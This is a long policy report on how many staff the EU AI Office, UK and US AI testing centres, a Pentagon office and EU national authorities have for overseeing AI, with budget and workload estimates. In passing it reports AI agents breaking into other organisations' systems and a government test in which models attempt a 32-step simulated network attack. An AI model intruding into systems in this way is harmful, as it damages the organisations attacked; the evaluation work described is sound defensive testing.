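Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, made the best-known demand for more staff in December 2024. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) called for more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. When he wrote it, the AI Office had about 85 staff, of whom around 30 worked specifically on implementing the Act. Politis' figure of 71 puts the units at about a third of the size Voss wanted, seven months after his deadline.

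Voss based his number on two comparisons. AISI had more than 150 staff and no law to enforce, and the Commission had promised 200 people for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These comparisons show that a team of 200 was politically possible, but not that enforcing the AI Act requires one. AISI does a lot of original research that a regulator could leave to others, and supervising social media involves different work from enforcing the AI Act. Voss did not estimate how many tasks the AI Office had or how long each would take.

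In 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase staffing to 160 by 2030. AI Founders reported the request but gives no calculation behind the figure. Its article measures the increase from 36 people, which suggests that the letter was about the safety unit. The whole AI Office already had more than 140 staff, so 160 would be a very modest request for it.

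In November 2026, three AI policy non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a more specific request in another open letter. They argued that the AI Act's most demanding rules rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in evaluations. This request is a better starting point for a staffing estimate because it identifies the work staff would do.

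A simple calculation with invented figures shows what such an estimate might look like. Suppose companies release 30 of the most capable models a year. Reading and questioning each safety report takes two people three weeks, and an independent evaluation takes five people eight weeks. The office also runs three investigations a year, each taking six people 22 weeks. Each person works 44 weeks a year.

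| Policy | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Read every report, test no models | 576 | 13 |
| Read every report, test 10 models | 976 | 22 |
| Read every report, test all 30 models | 1,776 | 40 |
| The same, with evaluation teams twice as large | 2,976 | 68 |

The number of staff needed depends mostly on how often and how thoroughly the AI Office tests models itself. On these assumptions, the present safety unit could run a selective programme, but properly checking every company's claims would need many more people. The table leaves out complaints, guidance, legal work and building testing tools, so the real totals would be higher. Anyone who asks for 160 or 200 people should be able to say which of these policies they have in mind.

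### What the comparison can isolate

AISI had hired about 90 technical staff by August 2025, less than two years after it opened, so an absolute shortage of qualified people cannot fully explain the AI Office's slower growth. Scarcity could still be part of the explanation, since AISI started seven months earlier and may have hired some of the best candidates first. At least two people later left the AI Office for AISI, and in a small field every such move helps one government at another's expense.

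The comparison is much less useful for choosing between the other explanations, because AISI had all its advantages at once: more money, a wider choice of nationalities, faster hiring and a location in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. It also offered researchers the chance to publish and pursue their own ideas. An Italian engineer living in London might have chosen AISI for the research, for the salary or to avoid moving.

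Pay is the easiest difference to price. Giving 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit an extra £40,000 a year each would cost £1.6 million, before pensions. That is about 4% of the office's €46.5 million budget, if that figure is annual. The obstacle to paying more is therefore likely to be the rules on grades, along with complaints from lawyers and economists on normal pay elsewhere in the Commission.

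Each body has records that could help distinguish between some of the other causes. AISI could count how many of its technical staff hold neither a British nor an EU passport. If 30 out of 100 did not, AISI would have lost at most those 30 people under a citizenship rule like the Commission's, widened to include British citizens, and fewer if good, eligible reserve candidates could have filled some of the posts. The AI Office could count how many candidates withdrew during the hiring procedure and ask them where they went. Many withdrawals would point to slow hiring, and a long list of good candidates from outside the EU would point to the citizenship rule.

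The effect of the AI Office's legal powers on recruitment is harder to measure. Some engineers may prefer a regulator that can fine a company to an institute that can only report a flaw, while others would rather do research than build a legal case. Comparing applications from 2024 with those from the July 2026 call might help, but AI agents were breaking into other organisations' systems at about the time of the call, and the publicity could have attracted applicants whatever powers the office had.

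The AI Office has also grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to have more than 140 staff when it began work the following month, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that size. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 people and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Several months later, Virkkunen still put the figure at only "more than 140". Slow hiring, departures or postponed posts could account for the shortfall.

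The much larger gap between the 71 people in the enforcement units and the 200 that Voss wanted is mostly a budget problem. Quicker procedures and better pay would help the Commission fill the 40 or so posts it has planned for 2027, but not the other 89, which are unfunded.

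## Before and after: the US government's AI testing centre

Comparing the American centre with its own past avoids many of the differences between AISI and the AI Office. Since 2023 the centre has stayed in the same department and has had no legal power over companies, and in recent years its budget from Congress has been flat. Its name, its leaders and the politicians in charge of it have changed.

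### A new office full of people on probation

At President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. The institute soon showed that it could recruit researchers when Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, announced her departure in early February 2025 and wrote that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) quotes her post. As the departing director, Kelly was not a neutral judge, but few other federal offices were testing frontier models.

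New federal employees usually serve a year of probation, during which an agency can dismiss them with little procedure. Because the institute was new and had recently succeeded in hiring, most of its staff were still on probation when President Trump took office in January 2025, which left it unusually exposed to dismissals.

On 19 February NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). That was about 15% of NIST's 3,400 staff. Some people had already received verbal notice, although officials had not settled the final number. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) put the planned figure at 497.

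The actual number was much smaller. On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios (2025). Axios places 42 of them in the offices that run the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories. Nextgov describes the same 42 as people NIST had hired under special provisions of that law, which also let it recruit scientists and engineers in other critical fields. By Nextgov's account, some of the 42 could have been AI specialists. But if Axios is right that the 73 included no technical staff, the institute lost no engineers in these dismissals.

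Accounts that rely on the planned number of dismissals therefore exaggerate the loss. Before the dismissals, Frazier compared "500 AI experts" with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022, but NIST's probationary staff also included people who worked on semiconductors and many other subjects.

Frazier's other argument, that experts might reconsider government jobs after seeing how little security they offered, is stronger. Job security is one of the few things a government can usually offer in place of a high salary. For twelve days, hundreds of people at NIST had reason to expect dismissal, and potential applicants could read about it. The week after the dismissals, judges in California and Maryland ordered several agencies to offer dismissed probationers their jobs back, in some cases only temporarily, according to AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025). Such orders probably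 do little to reassure a candidate who has an offer from a company.

### More work for the same money

Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. When he renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The standards had always been voluntary. Some people who had joined to work on safety may have left then, but the centre kept testing models and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September.

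The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, gave CAISI seventeen tasks. They include testing models for national security risks, tracking foreign competitors, writing voluntary standards and coordinating other agencies. But Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

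In December 2025 CAISI tried to recruit software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity specialists and structural biologists through NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and offered guest research posts as well as federal jobs. NIST advertised one vacancy for a specialist in AI measurement with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200.

The centre hired for its Frontier Assessment team under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the usual competition. According to the notice, reposted by FreshGovJobs, this authority covers occupations in which NIST has a "severe shortage of candidates". The phrase is weak evidence of scarcity because it is one of the legal grounds for using the faster procedure, so an agency that wants to hire quickly has an incentive to invoke it. The job did not require an unusual career. According to a matching notice on USAJOBS, the higher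 of its grades requires a year of senior experience in machine learning or software engineering, including leading technical teams, and unpaid work counts.

### Three leaders in about three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. Burns lasted four days and was reportedly pushed out, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the White House had discovered Burns's past work for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official, however, told Mitchell that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork, and thanked Burns for being willing to serve.

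The timing in these accounts could be compatible, since federal paperwork usually takes more than four days. But the department gave no reason, and the Post's explanation fits the circumstances. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk.

There are reasonable grounds for not putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing the models of Anthropic and its rivals, and a department with a clear rule on conflicts of interest would have applied it before appointing Burns, whose employment history was no secret. A published rule also lets candidates plan, whereas they can't predict which company the president will be quarrelling with next year. There are so few frontier developers that excluding the former staff of even one removes a sizeable share of the people with the most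 relevant experience.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In May he announced new testing agreements with developers. Under these agreements, companies often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from other agencies can join the tests, some of which take place in classified settings (NIST, 2026).

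Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not named one by 8 November. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since Fall left, while also running all of NIST. If scientists hesitate to join an office without a strong scientific leader, as Petropoulos and Reddel argue about Brussels, the vacancy will have made junior staff harder to recruit too.

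### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials.

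The pause had critics in Trump's own party. In a letter of 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). There is also a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helped to attack a network could be useful to an attacker.

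The centre continued to publish some of its work. NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. A joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed six days later. NIST also lists an item on a Z.ai model that came out in August, and new guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press therefore exaggerated when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

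Every individual model named on NIST's news page since the 2025 renaming is Chinese, which leaves a gap in public testing of American models. This was already the case before the June instruction, so the instruction may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what the public now learns from government testing. The testers asked each model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the written findings do not identify them.

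The assessment appeared a week after the model, which suggests that the centre still had capable testers in July, unless AISI did most of the work. But researchers who want to return to a university take a risk by joining an employer that can later suspend publication.

### Closer to the White House, and not hiring

By the autumn CAISI had become CAISSI and had stopped recruiting. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, describes six teams, each of which "is not hiring at this time". The only opening it mentions is a research associateship through the National Academies. Jobs require US citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco.

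Two weeks later, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

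The Associated Press then reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Formally, the centre still reports to the director of NIST. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more prominence and money.

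Both could happen, and they would probably attract different people. An engineer who wants to influence decisions might prefer a job near the White House, while one who wants to report test results no matter who dislikes them might prefer NIST, which has spent decades building a reputation for neutral measurement.

### What a full staff would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated what the centre would need to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan. IFP published the estimate to persuade Congress and the administration to spend more, and its paper compares the cost with that of a single F-35 fighter jet. But the paper states its assumptions clearly enough for a reader to rebuild most of the calculation.

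It starts with a salary of $195,200, the 2025 ceiling for grade GS-15. Multiplying this by 1.8 covers benefits, buildings and other running costs, and gives about $351,000 for each full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full working year. The remaining costs are percentages:

| Step | Cost per FTE |
|---|---|
| Salary | $195,200 |
| Multiplied by 1.8 | $351,360 |
| Plus 10% for other overhead | $386,496 |
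| Plus 10% of that for contracts and grants | $425,146 |
| Plus 8% of the $386,496 for computing | $456,065 |

IFP estimates the cost of four areas of work for a fully equipped centre: $3.5 million to bring expertise into government, $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to run tests and monitor the field, and $10.2 million to work with industry and other countries. At $351,360 per person, these amounts would pay for almost exactly 10, 70, 39 and 29 people. Managers, support staff and the percentages above bring the total to $84 million.

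Dividing various budgets by $456,065 shows roughly how many people each would support.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's allocation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus a share of a temporary federal loan | 33 |
| $20 million | A bill before the House of Representatives | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
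| $27 million | The president's budget request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped centre | 184 |
| $100 million | The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | 219 |

The limited centre would run basic tests and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with companies or other governments. The 2027 funding request would almost exactly cover its cost.

The calculation also gives the best available idea of how many people work at CAISI now. NIST describes its teams as small but gives no headcount on its careers page. If salaries were in the middle of the advertised range instead of at the top, the estimate for $15 million would rise from 33 to about 41, so a plausible range is 20 to 40 people. Staff on loan from other agencies would add to that, and unfilled posts would reduce it. In a centre this size, moving three senior officials to the White House would remove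 roughly a tenth of the staff.

IFP's assumptions raise the total in some ways and lower it in others. IFP admits that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. The multiplier is based on NIST as a whole, including laboratories with expensive equipment, so it may be too high for people who mostly need computers and a secure place to work. A multiplier of 1.4 would reduce the total from $84 million to about $65 million.

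Other assumptions seem to underestimate the cost. Computing would get only about $5.7 million of the $84 million, although frontier models often do better on a test when they have more computing power. IFP also expects tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which would free the people who built them for other work. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 assessment suggests that tests become outdated sooner. By July 2026, four publicly released models besides Kimi K3 had already completed the whole attack. If tests last only a year or two, the 70 people who develop tests and standards would have to keep replacing them.

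IFP's comparison with the UK is less useful. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as the UK does. But testing a model costs about the same whether the government paying for it is large or small.

Politicians from both parties accept that the centre needs more money. Kratsios told a House committee so in July, explaining that people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector. Obernolte, a Republican, proposed raising the bill's $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported it. The loan, $10 million from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, covered only the 2025 and 2026 financial years. Without new money, the centre's annual funding would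 fall by a third on 1 October 2026, the day after NIST updated the careers page. That could explain why no team was hiring, but so could the missing director or the planned move to the White House.

### Empty posts at the Pentagon

Funding posts does not guarantee that they will be filled. A Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Oliverio (2026) reported the finding that October in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

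The office had approval for ten jobs, but seven were vacant, which could be the result of low pay, slow hiring or a decision not to recruit. The Pentagon was cutting its civilian workforce at the time. The defence secretary ordered a reduction of 5% to 8% in February 2025, and much of it came from a scheme that encouraged people to resign, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Cuts on that scale make new appointments harder to justify, but they do not prove why these jobs stayed vacant.

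The department may also have had suitable people elsewhere without knowing it. The Pentagon had not finished defining and identifying its AI workforce, and GAO had recommended in an earlier review that it assign responsibility for that work. Without knowing which employees understood AI, the department would struggle to transfer any of them to an oversight office.

### Political decisions and the supply of experts

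The main events at CAISSI resulted from government decisions, not from a lack of qualified Americans. The administration removed Burns, who had already accepted the job of director, and higher pay would not have prevented that. It also planned to dismiss hundreds of NIST's newest staff and restricted what the centre could publish. Each of these decisions could leave the centre with fewer experts, or make it less attractive to them, without changing how many experts the country had.

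Pay and supply may still matter a great deal. Kratsios is probably right about private salaries, although the point is convenient for an official who has helped to manage the centre through some of this turmoil. Political decisions can also make people less willing to accept a pay gap. Somebody might give up $200,000 a year for three years of secure and interesting work, but not for a job that could end within months or change its purpose.

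It is much harder to say how many people the centre lost for political reasons. The Associated Press mentions departures without counting them, and AISI has also lost its chief scientist and research director without comparable political upheaval. Some of the Americans would have left anyway, especially any who had planned to stay only temporarily. Jobs at AI companies also became more attractive over the same period.

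Other governments may not face the same risks. Many European civil services have stronger employment protection, and few countries are home to a frontier developer that their leader could come into conflict with. The American case shows that a government can create its own staff shortage, but one centre is too little evidence to judge how often this happens elsewhere.

NIST could learn more about why staff leave the centre by checking its personnel files. If resignations cluster in the weeks after February 2025, April 2026 and June 2026, political decisions probably drove many of them. If people mostly leave after about two years, regardless of political events, the centre has an ordinary retention problem, which better pay and longer contracts might fix.

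## Records from EU member-state authorities

The US government had a working test centre and made it harder to staff. Many EU governments do not yet have one because they have not decided which office should do the work.

### What the Act requires of each country

By 2 August 2025, every member state had to designate its notifying and market surveillance authorities under the AI Act and choose a single point of contact for the public and other governments. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* notes that a state could appoint any kind of public body.

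Article 70 requires authorities to have adequate money and equipment, and staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. By the same August deadline, and every two years after that, each government must report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and assess whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, a committee of member-state representatives, but the Act does not require anyone to publish them. The Act also sets no minimum headcount, so a government with three well-informed officials could claim to comply.

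National authorities enforce the bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and the rules for most high-risk systems, including tools for hiring, marking exams and assessing credit. The AI Office handles general-purpose models and, since the 2026 amendments, some of the systems built on them.

### How many countries have complied

| Date | What governments had done | Member states (of 27) |
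|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Designated both types of authority | At most 6 |
| March 2026 | Had a contact point on the Commission's list | 8 |
| 17 June 2026 | Designated both types of authority | 9 |
| 17 June 2026 | Designated one, or announced or drafted plans | 12 |
| 17 June 2026 | Designated neither | 6 |

The June figures come from a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, and the March figure comes from Marcelin. The deadline figure is inferred from the tracker. Nine countries had designated both authorities by June 2026, but Italy, Slovenia and Finland did so through laws that took effect after August 2025, so at most six had done so by the deadline. Shortly after the deadline, 31 campaign groups complained in an open letter, published by epicenter.works, that almost no member state had complied.

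Germany's upper house cleared the implementing law in July, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement by the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies. Poland's lower house had passed its own law a month earlier.

The lists disagree in places. In spring 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of its eight contact points as awaiting a final national decision. One was Slovenia's, although the tracker lists the Slovenian law as in force since November 2025. The tracker counts Denmark as complete, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the country had not yet named a national supervisor. The 2025 Danish law may not cover the transparency rules that had just begun to apply, which would make both accounts correct.

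*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the international law firm CMS, gives a much larger number and concludes from an official list that member states did comply. The total works out to about 74 authorities per country, which makes sense only if it includes the bodies that already inspected toys, lifts and medical devices. Being on the list does not mean that such a body has an AI specialist.

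All 27 member-state governments have identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act. This was easy because it mostly meant listing equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities that already existed.

According to Agence Europe, the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 18 member states for failing to appoint an authority under the Data Governance Act, an older law on data sharing that requires few if any AI experts. In June 2026, 14 of those 18 had also not fully designated their AI authorities, compared with four of the other nine. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the delay in designating AI authorities comes from slow legislation and disputes between ministries, and would have happened even if AI experts were plentiful.

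Neither the Commission's list nor the tracker gives staff numbers or budgets, so anyone who wants to know how many governments have published them has to look country by country.

### Four countries, four designs

| | Spain | Ireland | Germany | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | New dedicated agency | 15 existing bodies, with a central AI office planned | Network regulator, with other federal and state bodies | Communications regulator, with other bodies |
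| Posts planned | 19 in one recruitment round | No figure in either list | 43 at the network regulator | No figure in either list |
| Posts filled | 15 of the 19 | No figure in either list | Law passed only in July 2026 | No figure in either list |
| Technical roles | At least 5 of the 15 | No figure in either list | Not separated from other specialist posts | No figure in either list |

Spain set up its agency, AESIA, in 2023, well before the deadline. In March 2025 AESIA opened a competition for 19 permanent posts, and announced the results fifteen months later, on 1 July 2026. According to AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026), 15 people won places, so four posts apparently stayed empty. Three of the 15 are specialists in computing applied to AI, one is a mathematician and one advises on AI innovation. Another eight have general graduate posts, and some of them may also have technical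 degrees.

Spain's slow procedure is part of the problem. In November 2025 AESIA gave applicants ten more working days to submit their documents (AESIA, 2026). The agency also seems to have had few technical candidates to choose from. The four successful specialists in computing and mathematics scored 53 points on average, compared with 67 for the eight general graduates. The exams may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison is rough.

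AESIA has also looked for faster ways to recruit. In August 2026 it advertised more posts for which the agency's head chooses among existing civil servants (BOE, *Resolución de 10 de agosto de 2026*, 2026). Spain's science foundation, FECYT, has offered a temporary scientific placement connected with AESIA's work on disinformation (FECYT, 2025).

Ireland gave the job of enforcing the EU AI Act to existing regulators. The Central Bank supervises AI in financial services, and the enterprise minister is the contact point and the notifying authority for machinery, toys and lifts, according to Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*. In September 2025 the government declared Ireland one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025), where being ready meant having named 15 authorities.

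This design uses people who already know banks or medical devices, but it spreads technical staff thinly. If each of the 15 bodies had two people who could test an AI system, so that one could cover for the other, Ireland would need 30. A central team could probably be much smaller. The government planned to open a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate the other bodies, and that office would be the obvious place for it.

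Germany has published the most detailed staffing plan. According to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the government's bill of March 2026, the network regulator needs 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts. An earlier draft had put the total at 129, three times as many. The government decided to create fewer posts before anybody had tried to fill them.

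The 43 posts are only a small part of the German total. The bill also gives the working time, in minutes, that each authority will need. At 1,600 hours per person per year, this comes to about 96 full-time staff across all the federal bodies and about 231 in the 16 states, whose inspectors already check most products. The states' figure is an estimate scaled up from the states that answered a survey. The same conversion reproduces the bill's own figures for several agencies, such as 13 posts at the federal cybersecurity office.

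For market surveillance, 86% of the states' working time would come from staff in a civil service grade that usually requires a bachelor's degree. At the network regulator, 73% would come from the next grade up. The first people to examine an AI product will therefore mostly be generalist inspectors, who can read documents critically with some training but will need help with tests.

The German government expects a shortage of AI specialists and argued for concentrating supervision because separate authorities would compete for the same people. It also expects to need outside experts at first, since its own staff often have broad knowledge but too little depth in particular areas of AI. Even so, the states will supervise their own public bodies' use of AI. The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, warned that a firm selling software to schools might have to deal with 16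 authorities, and doubted that all the state data protection offices could find the staff. Its members would benefit from having one regulator instead of 16, but the government raised a similar concern about staffing.

The duty is hard for a small country such as Slovenia to meet. Its communications regulator is the contact point, other bodies share market surveillance, and five more act as notifying authorities. Slovenia has two million people to Germany's 84 million, and if it had as many staff per inhabitant as the German bill implies, it would have about eight. The variety of AI systems on sale does not shrink in proportion to population, so those eight people would have to cover the same range as their German counterparts: 20 product laws, from toys to medical devices, as well as hiring, education, credit and policing.

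### What one inspection involves

If someone complains that a program for ranking job applicants favours men, the inspector first has to establish that the program counts as high-risk, since the developer can argue that it performs only a minor task. The inspector then examines the technical documentation, which should describe the program's purpose, design, training data, test results and known weaknesses.

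Market surveillance authorities can demand the data sets used to train and test a hiring program. An inspector would check whether women appear in them often enough and who decided which past applicants were "good". If the labels came from managers' past hiring decisions, the program may have learned the managers' preferences.

The authority can also test the program, either by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name or by comparing real applicants. Comparing real applicants takes much more data. The authority would need about 1,600 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that a program shortlists 50% of men and 45% of women. It can then use the program's logs to check whether the program behaves the same way at an employer as it did in the test, and whether the staff who are supposed to check its rankings ever change them.

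Under Article 74 of the Act, an authority can demand source code only if the code is necessary for the assessment and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. If the program is built on machine learning, the authority may learn little from the code, because the program's behaviour comes mostly from its trained parameters.

The figures below are invented, to illustrate how much specialist time such a case might take.

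| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the program is high-risk and plan the case | 3 |
| Read the technical documentation | 10 |
| Examine the training and test data | 15 |
| Test the program | 20 |
| Check the logs and how employers use it | 7 |
| Question the developer and read the replies | 10 |
| Write up the findings and answer objections | 15 |
| Read source code (20 days, in one case out of four) | 5 |
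| **Average total** | **85** |

Ten people working 200 days each have 2,000 working days a year. If complaints, guidance, training and meetings take up 30% of that, 1,400 days remain, enough for about 16 full inspections. A paper check, limited to reviewing the documentation and sending a short letter, might take 15 days, so the same team could instead do ten full inspections and 36 paper checks.

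The number of inspections depends heavily on how many of the ten people can do technical work. Examining data, running tests, and reading logs and code take 47 of the 85 days. If five people can do this work, the team can still finish about 15 cases a year. If only two can, it finishes about six, and hiring more lawyers would not raise that number.

German agencies declined to estimate how long a typical case would take, because they had no comparable earlier work and the cases would differ too much. They thought any figure would be falsely precise. This is a fair objection to this table too, but a government that cannot estimate its workload has no good way to show that its resources are adequate.

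### Sharing scarce experts

Many countries will be inspecting the same products, so sharing the work could save a lot of time. If 27 authorities each spent 85 days inspecting the same hiring program, the total would be 2,295 days. If one authority did the full inspection and the other 26 each spent five days checking how the results applied to them, the total would be 215 days.

The AI Act lets national authorities propose joint investigations with the Commission. They can also ask the Scientific Panel for advice, although their governments may have to pay for the experts' time. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one EU testing support structure, which would test products for national authorities on request. This could help Slovenia more than Germany, since a small country cannot justify its own laboratory.

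Germany is trying something similar at home with a coordination and competence centre at its network regulator. The state of Hessen welcomed the idea but questioned whether the centre could supply the right expertise soon. It also pointed out that state authorities would still have to examine AI systems themselves and would need qualified staff to do so. A shared laboratory can test the hiring program, but someone in Wiesbaden or Ljubljana has to notice that it needs testing, describe the problem and defend the result in a local court. Pooling therefore reduces the need for test designers much more than the need for critical readers.

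The German argument that separate authorities would compete for the same specialists also applies across 27 countries, and so supports the further step of moving supervision to Brussels. The 2026 amendments partly take that step. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on the procedural rules the Commission has since drafted for the AI Office's cases involving AI systems. But the AI Office is also short of staff, so transferring work to it without transferring posts would only move the shortage from national authorities to Brussels.

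Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make it less clear whether national authorities or the AI Office is responsible, which could delay action. If a small company's recruitment agent runs on another firm's model and starts rejecting older applicants, the fault might lie in the model, which the AI Office supervises, or in the company's instructions to it, which a national authority would examine. Both authorities need someone who understands the technology well enough to tell the other what to look for.

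### Does postponement help?

In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. For uses such as hiring and education, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, which gives authorities 16 more months. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027, which gives authorities another year.

Spain's experience suggests this is barely enough. The Council of the EU, in which national governments vote, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. A country that opened a competition that day and took as long as AESIA would choose its recruits in early October 2027. If its paperwork also took as long as AESIA's, it might sign the last contracts around the start of December, just as the first rules take effect, leaving the new staff no time to learn the job. Countries that still have to pass a law before they can recruit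 would miss the date unless they hired faster than Spain.

Delay can also remove the pressure to hire. In their letter, the 31 campaign groups described a vicious circle in which talk of postponement made governments afraid of wasting effort, and the lack of national authorities then became a reason to postpone. The groups were campaigning against any delay and gave no example of a government that had stopped work for this reason. Their account is still plausible, because a finance ministry can easily refuse to fund inspectors whose inspections would not begin until 2028.

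The evidence so far is mixed. The German and Polish laws advanced in the same weeks as the postponement, and AESIA kept recruiting afterwards. According to Uuk, governments compared their experience of market surveillance and of the banned practices at the AI Board's meeting in November 2026, so some had evidently begun this work. But six countries had not designated any authorities by June, ten months after a deadline that the postponement did not change.

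Those countries already have work to do, whatever happens to the high-risk rules, because the bans have applied since February 2025. While Germany's law was still a draft, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that nobody could enforce the bans effectively there because no authority existed to receive complaints. A government that has hired inspectors could use these early cases to train them before the larger workload arrives.

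The governments' next reports on money and staff are due by 2 August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules apply. If the Commission published them, with posts planned, posts filled and technical roles for every country, readers could see which governments had used the extra time. Where a government still had no posts, a lack of applicants would be an unlikely explanation for its lack of staff.

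## Indices and country cases outside the major AI powers

Most governments outside the EU have no comparable duty to report how many people they employ to oversee AI. International comparisons therefore tend to start with indices, which combine dozens of statistics into one score per country. Their skills scores are based mainly on data about education, research and the wider workforce, so they are a poor guide to the skills of government staff.

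### What the indices measure

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, scores 195 countries on how well their governments can use AI to benefit the public. The 2025 edition of its Government AI Readiness Index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) groups 69 indicators into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Skills fall mainly under development and diffusion, where they are treated as the "human capital" that companies, researchers and civil society need. UCLA's *Data Critique* traces the human-capital score in the 2024 edition to sources such as UNESCO, the software platform GitHub and a university ranking. These sources describe a country's graduates and programmers, few of whom may work for its government.

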